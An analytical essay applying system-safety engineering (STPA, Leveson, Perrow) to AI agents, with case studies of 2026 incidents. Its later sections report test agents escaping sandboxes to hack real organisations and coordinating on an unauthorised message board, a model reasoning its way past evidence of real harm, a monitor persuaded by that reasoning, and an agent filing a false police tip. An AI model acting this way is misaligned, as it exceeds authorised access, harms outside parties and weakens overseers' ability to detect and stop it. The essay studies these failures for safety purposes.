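One such scenario occurred in September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in bad weather. Its software blocked reverse thrust until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, because reverse thrust in the air is dangerous. According to Thomas (2018), the software's conditions for this included a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down on one side first because of a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. Reverse thrust remained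 unavailable for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. It ran off the end, and two people died.

The software had worked as designed. Its guardrail against a pilot's mistake was sensible, but in these conditions it blocked the action the pilots needed. An analyst considering the entry "slows down too late after touchdown" would have to ask how the computer could register a landed aircraft as airborne, and might arrive at a crosswind and a wet runway, though this is much easier to see in hindsight. After the accident, Airbus reduced the threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons, a typical fly-fix-fly change.

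### Whether hazards can be designed out

Leveson ranks the possible responses to a hazard. The best is to eliminate it from the design. If this is impossible, engineers should make it rarer, then keep it from leading to an accident, and only as a last resort limit the damage.

Some of Leveson's best evidence that prevention can work comes from American submarines. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme to keep its submarines watertight and make sure they can recover from flooding. In *Safety III*, Leveson writes that the US had previously lost a submarine every two to three years in peacetime, and that in the next 57 years it lost none that was in the programme. At the old rate it would have lost between 19 and 28. That difference is too large for luck to be a plausible explanation, though submarines also improved in other ways. Other industries might not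 do as well, because SUBSAFE covers one hazard in a small fleet with a single disciplined owner.

#### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow is more pessimistic. After the Three Mile Island accident, he argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with two features. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that components can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. Adding safety devices makes a system more complex and can itself cause accidents. In 1966 the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan partly melted after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic.

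Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling are dangerous, but they object that Perrow considers only one remedy, redundancy, or adding backups. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to interact, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug them in wrongly. Many such measures make a system simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident, since a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing what might sink the ship.

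This is a good answer to the claim that safety measures always add complexity, but a weaker one to the claim that accidents are inevitable. Dulac and colleagues concede that complex, tightly coupled designs often do more and work more efficiently, and that engineering alone cannot settle how much of this to give up for safety. If owners refuse to give it up, Perrow may be right that accidents are inevitable in the systems they build. Leveson's practical advice also converges with Perrow's in the extreme case, since she notes that the surest protection against a nuclear bomb exploding accidentally is not to build it.

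#### The high-reliability school

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. They attributed the good records to agreement on the importance of safety, constant learning, extensive redundancy and a "culture of reliability" in which trained staff can act on their own authority.

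Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations avoid the problem Perrow described because their work is neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so they have time to correct a mistake before it spreads. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing, but this is a simple decision, and the sailor cannot order a landing to go ahead.

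In a more connected system, people working separately can make sensible decisions that are dangerous in combination. One example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The harbour's ramp could not reach the upper car deck at high spring tides, so the crew filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. To keep to the schedule, the first officer returned to the wheelhouse before the ship left its moorings, as was common, instead of staying to check the doors. The people who planned the ship, the harbour and the timetable did not see how their choices would combine. The example is less clear than the Mars lander because a crew member had the job of closing the doors and didn't do it, so greater reliability would have helped.

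Redundancy also gives less protection when one cause can affect every backup. In the 1980s, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all its engines because mechanics had fitted new oil plugs without their sealing rings. A fourth engine serviced by the same mechanics would probably have had the same fault.

One part of the case against the high-reliability school has little evidence behind it. Dulac and colleagues suggest that aircraft carriers become less safe in combat, but they found no statistics on this, and one of their two examples, the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner, involved a cruiser. They agree with the school that other organisations should copy much of the carriers' safety culture, but object to calling it reliability. A sailor who breaks a rule to prevent an accident is acting safely but unreliably, and an organisation that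 rewards only reliability could discourage this.

### How well STPA works

According to *An STPA Primer* (2013), STPA identifies all the causes that other techniques do. The handbook says this held in every comparison, and that STPA also found many more scenarios and took much less time and money. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. This would be impressive evidence, but the claims come from the method's developers, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details.

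*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports a small experiment with more mixed results. In it, 21 students applied STPA and two older methods to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The older methods were fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and failure modes and effects analysis, which works forwards from the ways each part can fail. The students' ratings of how easy the methods were to understand and use did not differ significantly. STPA covered more different software safety requirements but took these inexperienced analysts longer. This supports the claim that STPA finds more and counts against the claim that it is always faster. With so few participants, none of them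 professionals, the experiment doesn't settle either question for industry.

The number of combinations to analyse can grow quickly. If a system has ten commands, and the safety of each depends on six conditions, each with three possible values, then each command has 3⁶ = 729 contexts. With four types of unsafe action, analysts would have 29,160 combinations to consider. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with an abstract model and adding detail only as the analysis requires it. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, applies the same idea to the fourth step. Analysts begin with a few broad scenarios, which reviewers can easily check for coverage, and refine those for which they have not found a solution.

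Results also depend on who does the analysis. Leveson emphasises that a system is an abstraction and that its boundary is a choice. Two teams could draw different boundaries around the Walkerton waterworks, and the team that left out the ministries would miss the broken reporting line. The fixed form of the third step reduces this dependence on the analyst. 向山 (2025), in Japanese guidance on the method, explains that filling in a template makes the results somewhat more objective and complete, while analysts who just look at the diagram and think of scenarios may be biased or leave large gaps. The fourth step has been less structured. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a more formal version is more repeatable and often catches flaws that nobody knew about, but has more rules and takes longer to teach.

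Another common criticism is that STPA produces no probabilities, so a manager cannot use it to judge which of two hazards is more likely. Leveson omits them on purpose. Data are seldom available early in a design, and she argues that software errors and human decisions do not occur at random like the failure of a worn bearing. She also distrusts the probabilities that engineers do produce. The maker of a lithium-ion battery for airliners estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. At the estimated rate, about 60,000 aircraft would have had to fly continuously for those two weeks to produce two such events on average.

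Some probability estimates are good, although the battery example shows that they can also be badly wrong. Regulators have successfully used measured shutdown rates to decide how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport. Probabilities are useful where a component fails roughly at random and has a long record, and much less useful for a new design or a missing requirement. STPA users can rank their findings by the severity of losses, but a limited budget may force them to consider likelihood as well. Some have looked for ways to add a ranking. Berger's *STPA Guide* offers optional extensions to the method and lists among its keywords the Risk Priority Number, a score that engineers use in older methods to decide which failures to address first.

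The last criticism is that nobody can prove an analysis complete. Leveson and Thomas write that the four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete", which is logically plausible. A command is either given or not, and if it is given, it can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But analysts using all four types can still miss a hazard, command or context. To find the problem at the English reactor, they would have had to treat "leave the controls as they are" as a command and consider it just after the computer had added catalyst.

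Leveson replies that an incomplete analysis can still prevent whole classes of accidents, and that engineers should revise it as they learn more. Her approach in *Safety III* includes learning from accidents, incidents and audits. System safety therefore still needs experience from service to find what the analysts missed, so somebody has to notice the early incidents and report them to people who can change the design.

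## System-safety analysis of AI agents in use

An agent of the kind LeCun proposes can stay within all its guardrails and still contribute to an accident. Suppose such an agent controls the batch reactor from the earlier example, whose temperature must not exceed 180 °C. Engineers have retrained the agent's world model until its predictions are never more than 2 °C too low. They have also set a 2 °C safety margin, so the agent accepts any plan with a predicted peak of 178 °C or less, and the real peak never exceeds 180 °C. Both the agent and the rest of the plant are hypothetical.

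### A hazard analysis of the reactor agent

STPA starts by identifying the losses to prevent, which at this plant are death or injury, a toxic release into the neighbourhood, equipment damage and lost production.

The danger in this reactor comes from pressure. Above 170 °C, a side reaction gives off gas, and in about one batch in 50 the gas comes in a sudden burst. A relief valve opens at 8 bar and lets the gas escape into a catch tank. The vessel can hold 10 bar, and a burst that could not escape would raise the pressure to 20 bar. The hazard is therefore that the reactor is above 170 °C and has no open path for the gas. The safety constraint is that there must always be an open path above that temperature.

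The engineers who chose the 180 °C limit assumed the relief valve would work. The limit is right as long as it does, so the guardrail enforces only part of the constraint.

The control structure includes everyone who can change the state of the reactor:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set output targets, write procedures, pay for maintenance | Production figures, incident reports |
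| Operator | Starts and stops batches, changes the agent's limits | Display, alarms |
| Agent | Adjusts the heater and the valves for feed, catalyst and cooling water | Temperature and flow sensors |
| Vendor | Updates the world model | Logs of predictions and measurements |
| Maintenance staff | Isolate equipment and return it to service | Work orders, inspection results |

The maintenance staff are easy to leave out because they don't run the reactor. Analysts would find them by asking who else can move each valve, and would then notice that the agent gets no feedback from the staff.

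Each of the four types of unsafe control action has at least one example here:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not stop the batch when the pressure alarm sounds |
| Given when unsafe | The agent holds the reactor at 178 °C while the relief valve is out of service |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The vendor installs a new world model in the middle of a batch |
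| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent shuts off the cooling water before the reaction has finished |

The vendor's action is unsafe because the 2 °C margin depends on the old model's errors. The new model might be 4 °C too low on some plans, and nobody at the plant would know until someone measured the error.

### An accident in which every part works

The agent's unsafe action in the table could come about like this:

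1. Maintenance staff close a hand valve beneath the relief valve so that they can inspect it. Their procedure allows this for up to 48 hours, and they record it on a work order.
2. They need a spare part, so they leave the hand valve closed overnight.
3. The night operator goes through the checklist for a new batch. It covers raw materials, cooling water and sensors, but not open work orders.
4. The agent looks for the fastest permitted plan. Its state includes temperatures, flows and quantities, but no variable for the relief valve. It picks a plan with a predicted peak of 178 °C.
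5. The reactor reaches 178 °C and gives off a burst of gas. The alarm sounds and the operator stops the batch at once, but the pressure passes 10 bar within seconds and the vessel bursts.

Every part met its specification. The relief valve would have opened at 8 bar if the gas had reached it, and the vessel withstood its rated pressure. The world model predicted 178 °C, which is what the sensor measured. The log therefore contains no prediction error for engineers to correct, unlike in the earlier example, where the same reactor overheated to 183 °C. Adding a pressure reading to the agent's state would not have helped, because the pressure was normal until the burst.

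By a rough estimate, a more reliable relief valve would help little. At 300 batches a year, the reactor has about six gas bursts. If the valve sticks once in 1,000 attempts to open, sticking causes 0.006 accidents a year. If staff isolate the valve for two days a year while production continues, isolation causes about 0.033 accidents a year (6 × 2/365). The total is 0.039, or one accident every 26 years. A valve ten times as reliable would reduce the total by only 14 percent, to one accident every 30 years.

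Real plants have had accidents of this kind. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its relief valve, and 167 people died. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, list Three Mile Island as a case of fragmented knowledge about the state of maintenance.

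### What a guardrail can and cannot fix

Engineers could fix part of this problem inside the agent. They could fit a position sensor to the hand valve, add its reading to the agent's state and forbid plans above 170 °C while the valve is closed. The agent should treat a missing signal as a closed valve.

A simpler guardrail would not need the sensor. If the agent accepted only plans with a predicted peak of 168 °C or less, the reactor would never reach 170 °C and the side reaction would not start. This would remove the hazard from the design, which is the best kind of remedy in Leveson's ranking. It might also add about an hour to a four-hour batch. The managers, not the agent, have to decide whether the delay is worthwhile, and they need to know how the extra hour makes the process safer.

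Other remedies work outside the agent:

- The plant could install two relief valves behind a changeover valve that cannot close off both. Staff could then inspect one while the other protects the vessel, whatever the agent does.
- An interlock could cut power to the heater whenever the hand valve is closed. It should be a separate circuit, so that a fault in the agent or an update from the vendor cannot disable it.
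- The operator's checklist could include open work orders, and managers could schedule inspections between batches.
- The contract with the vendor could forbid updates until somebody has measured the new model's largest error.

A more capable agent would make use of feedback such as work orders, but people would still have to provide it. LeCun could fairly reply that the agent would read the orders itself, and language models can already read such documents. It would still need access to the maintenance system, though, and staff would have to file the order before they touched the valve.

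### System-safety studies of AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a language-model agent that writes code and runs experiments inside an AI company. Nobody knows whether this agent is trustworthy, so other models and a human auditor check its work. Mylius took the set-up from other researchers' sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

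The analysis covers 14 entities, from the user to the team that can shut the agent down. It lists six losses, all from the company's point of view, including lost intellectual property, damage to its reputation and breaches of the law. Mylius shows four of 18 hazards and traces one, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, through four unsafe control actions.

In one scenario, the responsible team detects an attempt to send data out but delays the shutdown because the company is under competitive pressure to finish its research. The security staff lack the authority to insist, and the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough. Tests of the model alone could not reveal this delay, because it depends on who in the company can overrule whom. In another scenario, the agent persuades the human auditor that suspicious work is harmless.

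Mylius's study is good evidence that analysts can apply STPA to an AI agent, but weaker evidence that they should prefer it to other methods. Mylius assumed that an earlier threat model had supplied the hazards, so the study doesn't test whether STPA would have found them. The results are qualitative, and the system was hypothetical. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. STPA differs more clearly from the approach in the AI companies' published safety frameworks, which mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting but no systematic method for finding hazards.

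Mylius recommends that a company try STPA on a single threat first and track the cost, which may be modest. In a pilot at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and correcting these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025), of Delft University of Technology, argues more broadly that the *International AI Safety Report* mistakes the reliability of a model for safety. The report, to which 96 experts contributed, defined the safety of an AI system mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and its definition of a system included models, interfaces and filters but not users. Dobbe gives the example of a very accurate face-recognition system, which can do great harm when used by people who want to marginalise a group. He also argues that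 an unreliable model can be used safely. Weather models often make wrong predictions, but aviation can use them safely because new measurements correct the forecast and pilots train for sudden changes.

The weather example is better than the face recognition example. The harm from face recognition comes from someone's intention, so a critic could call it a crime instead of an accident and leave it to the law. With weather models, the people around an unreliable component make it safe to use, which is Leveson's point.

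Dobbe also doubts that developers can make a finished model safe by training it further or filtering its outputs. LeCun has similar doubts about language models, but he wants a new architecture, while Dobbe says that engineers must derive a model's requirements from the setting where people will use it. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Taken literally, this is too strong, since his own weather example shows that a fallible component can be part of a safe system. A more defensible conclusion is that no developer can certify a general model as safe for every use. For many safety-critical tasks, Dobbe would choose a simpler model that engineers can analyse.

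Kroll and colleagues took their title from Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and from the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of a model's accuracy. They find the same faults in AI development as in disasters such as Chernobyl, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth, rush their work and suppress bad news. Organisations also infer that a system is safe because its components are, and blame operators when it proves unsafe.

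One of the AI examples is a model that helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used patients' health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. A model that predicted costs perfectly would have made the same error.

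Kroll and colleagues don't think a company can solve the problem by appointing an official critic. Engineers at NASA's contractor warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, but managers launched it anyway. A critic needs independence, information and some real influence over the decision.

Kroll and colleagues count the submarine USS Scorpion as a loss within the SUBSAFE programme, while Leveson writes that the Navy has lost no submarine that was in it. The two accounts presumably differ on whether the Scorpion qualified, because the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner.

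Nearly all of the study's cases went badly, a common weakness in research on disasters. Many organisations rush and dislike bad news without having a catastrophe. The cases make it plausible that these habits are dangerous, but they cannot show how much each habit raises the risk.

### Whether misuse is the designer's problem

A defender of LeCun might accept all this and still say that engineers are responsible for the machine and society is responsible for what people do with it. On this view, a knife maker isn't responsible for stabbings, and the developer of a general AI model has even less idea what its customers will do. The defender might add that operators who run a plant with its relief valve closed are solely to blame for the result.

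In the early twentieth century, factory owners and machine designers similarly blamed injuries on workers who misused the machines. Kroll and colleagues quote a contrasting principle from 1915, that if an operator's act is essential to safety, the machine should mechanically prevent the operator from going on without performing it. A microwave oven that will not start with its door open follows this principle, as would an interlock on the reactor's heater.

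The principle makes sense because designers often have more control over a mistake than the person who makes it. The Kegworth pilots overlooked a vibration gauge whose small pointer someone else had chosen. Dobbe applies this to AI. Once developers know that a model malfunctions under certain conditions, they can foresee the resulting harm, while a lay user often has no way to notice the malfunction. The companies that develop and deploy the model should therefore be responsible for preventing the harm.

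Blaming the operator can also hide faults in the system. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. In 2018, an Uber test car in automatic mode killed a woman pushing a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the woman. The driver was not watching the road properly, but people are generally poor at supervising a machine that hardly ever needs them, so punishing one driver does little to make the next one more attentive.

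The objection is stronger for deliberate abuse. A developer can refuse some customers and block some requests, but only laws and police can deal with a determined criminal. Safeguards against users also have drawbacks, as the Warsaw landing accident showed.

In STAMP, however, society is part of the system, so assigning a duty to regulators, employers or courts doesn't release the designer from responsibility. In the reactor example, the people who set the 180 °C limit should tell the plant's operators that the limit depends on a working relief valve. The operators then have to keep the valve working, or lower the limit when they can't.

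### Test agents that reached real systems in 2026

Several AI companies had to examine their own control structures in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board.

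The disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

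All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model had internet access because of a configuration error that neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about, although the prompt said it had none. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

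In STAMP's terms, Anthropic and its partner had a wrong process model. Both thought the exercise was cut off from the internet, and the prompt gave the AI model the same false information. Checking the connections beforehand could have corrected the error, and monitoring the logs in real time could have exposed it sooner. Anthropic acknowledges that it had neither safeguard in place.

### LeCun's explanation and Anthropic's

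LeCun told Forlini he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained the agents, and called them "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

LeCun's own explanation is system-level, since he attributes the incidents to problems with containment and human oversight and to a lack of expertise in the companies. A system-safety engineer would also start looking there. This explanation is hard to reconcile with his claim to Fridman that AI needs no specific safety provisions, only better AI. A sandbox is a specific safety provision that doesn't improve the model but is meant to protect everyone else if the model does something wrong.

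Some people in the industry have drawn the opposite lesson from similar concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, which have specialised safety staff and outside regulators.

Anthropic's July report came close to LeCun's view. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. By September, the company had partly changed its mind. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic still names the configuration error as the proximate cause and believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But it also found two faults in the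 models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, in which it persists with a task even when this could lead to harm.

The evidence for these faults is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points midway through the incident and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed the same outputs to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

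Claude Opus 4.7 fits LeCun's description better. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the fictional target had the same name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A prompt that clearly stated the scope might have prevented this incident.

A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. It carried on in most reruns, so the company thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

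The phrase "exactly what they've been asked to do" is therefore roughly accurate for Opus 4.7 but misleading for Mythos 5. It also doesn't match METR's account of OpenAI's agents well, unless "asked" refers only to the final goal and not to the limits on how to reach it. But instructions are usually incomplete, so a developer who wants an agent to respect such limits has to be able to rely on it to do so without complete instructions.

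The two explanations are compatible, since an incident of this kind needs both an open connection and a model that misuses it. The incident rate is the share of tests with an open connection multiplied by the share of those tests in which the model attacks. In Anthropic's simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. If the share of tests with an open connection stayed the same, this improvement would prevent about five-eighths of the incidents. Closing every connection would prevent all of them, so LeCun's remedy is more effective for these tests.

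This remedy is not always available. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a leaky sandbox cannot explain the incident. Many customers also give agents internet access because the work requires it. For them, q is 1, and safety depends on the model's behaviour and on other safeguards.

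Anthropic's released models also run with classifiers that block cyberattacks. The tests left them out to measure the models' full abilities. The company found that the classifiers would have blocked all three incidents reported in July. It also thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack.

#### How the organisation shaped the model

The behaviour of Mythos 5 also had organisational causes. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. It gave one version some early training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded it for accepting failure instead of working around the obstacle. Anthropic released the other version. Employees had found it much more usable, and tests at the time suggested that it was only slightly less aligned.

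Anthropic now considers this a mistake. It later trained a version of Mythos 5 on a wider set of alignment tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The evaluation used only 12 simulated scenarios, but the difference was large enough that the decision probably mattered. System-safety engineers would place this decision in the upper part of the control structure, where people weigh safety against usefulness. Better feedback about the risk might have led those people to choose differently.

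Mylius described a scenario in which an agent talks a human auditor into approving its work. A year later, one of Anthropic's monitors had a similar problem. Anthropic tested the monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. The extra information made the monitor much worse, and developers could have discovered this only by testing it together with a model that reasons in a biased way.

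These findings are hard to reconcile with the position of Kroll and colleagues, who reject questions about risk "from AI" because they think such questions distract from real systems. An analysis of the Mythos 5 incident that covered only the organisation would leave out an important cause, which is that the model continued despite plenty of evidence that its targets were real. The reactor agent, by contrast, had no evidence that the relief valve was closed. A good system-safety analysis has to include component faults, as Leveson's method does.

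Anthropic was assessing its own model, and when the assessment appeared, METR had agreed to investigate the Claude incidents independently but had not completed that work. Still, Anthropic had little commercial reason to call its own product misaligned, especially after blaming a configuration error in July. It did have a political reason, because it uses the incidents to argue for slower AI development. The reruns are more persuasive than Anthropic's judgement because they compare the model's behaviour under different conditions.

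### The false police tip

An agent caused a different kind of incident on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic said that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Submitting a tip is an obvious example task on a page that collects tips. LeCun's explanation fits this case well, because the people who designed the task had apparently not considered what it would mean on such a page. An analyst using STPA could have asked when the command "submit this form" would be unsafe.

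CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Feedback failed because the police had no obvious way to know that an AI model had written the tip, and Anthropic, which had the means to find out, did not tell them sooner. Slow detection and slow reporting need different remedies. A company can detect such events faster with better monitoring, but faster reporting requires a rule about who must inform outsiders and how soon.

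The cybersecurity incidents had also taken a long time to discover. The earliest of the three that Anthropic reported in July dated from April, and the fourth had happened in January, about seven months before anyone found it. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the cases it described, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own.

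Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test in real time if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. These monitors would probably not have stopped the police tip, because visiting web pages was part of the task. A rule against submitting anything to a live site without its owner's consent would have stopped it if something outside the model had enforced the rule.

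## Whether learning from failure works for AI as it did for engines

The slow discovery of the 2026 test incidents matters for the turbojet analogy because engineers cannot correct a failure that nobody has noticed. Jet engines improved under five conditions: most failures were survivable, people noticed and explained them, designs stayed fairly stable, many copies were in service, and the better tests resembled real use. Driverless taxis probably come closer to these conditions than any other AI that acts on its own in public, and they have driven far enough to produce results.

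### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that people driving that distance in the same cities would have been in about 1,020 crashes in which somebody was hurt. Its cars were in about 180, or 82 percent fewer, counting crashes regardless of fault. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the estimate for human drivers is about 58, and Waymo's cars were in 3. Such a small count makes the comparison less certain, but even the top of its 95 percent confidence interval, about 9 crashes, would be 85 percent fewer than expected.

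Waymo is assessing its own cars, and the result depends partly on how it adjusts the data. Police never hear of about a third of the injury crashes that human drivers have, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent. The advantage over human drivers still looks real, because an independent study also found it. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police.

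But neither figure shows how the cars became safer. The turbojet argument depends on a crash rate that falls as engineers correct faults, and an average over several years can't show a fall. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in an interview with Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by cars that have since changed. Downer's account of airliners, by contrast, depends on designs that change slowly.

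The human rates also exclude freeways, where Waymo had its worst trouble of 2026.

### A freeway fault that came back

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past warning signs into a closed construction zone near Phoenix, and the same thing happened there five more times on 19 April, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

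Waymo paused its freeway service and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. It was still developing a remedy when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote its recall letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The problem then returned, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

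On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its spokesperson told KQED that the new incursions came after corrective actions for the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). A Waymo car had also appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It was still working on the remedy when Claims Journal published *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) on 23 November.

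Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and that its cars hit nothing there. LeCun could fairly call this the process he describes, because the fault appeared at a survivable scale and the company withdrew the service before anyone died. But the first repair failed, and a regulator had to intervene before the second pause.

The DMV acted on a hazard without waiting for an accident. A car moving at speed through a closed lane could kill a road worker standing there. The 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is poor evidence against this danger, since it is an average over city streets and contains almost no information about that worker's risk.

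An ordinary reliability figure would not have given much warning either. In May, the company said its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, 11 wrong entries in the 40 days to 9 November come to one in about 36,000 passages. The failure rate on freeways must be higher, because the 10,000 presumably includes city streets. Still, a component that fails once in 36,000 attempts would meet many specifications.

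All 13 entries for the spring incidents fell on three days. Engine parts usually wear out at different times, while cars running the same program can make the same mistake at the same closure within hours. Engineers therefore learn less from many identical copies than from the same number of independent trials, and the copies can do more harm before anyone reacts.

Shared software has a compensating advantage because one correction can reach every copy quickly. Waymo took 12 days to update its whole affected fleet in November 2025, after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. By contrast, in the 20 months after the first Southwest fan-blade failure in 2016, inspectors missed the crack that would cause the fatal one.

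Waymo repaired the school-bus fault quickly but apparently incompletely. By the company's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the software had prioritised getting out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* notes that the recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, so an update had probably introduced the fault. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, and that the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). If the lack of citations reflects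 the cars' behaviour, the cycle of correction eventually worked, but it took more than one round.

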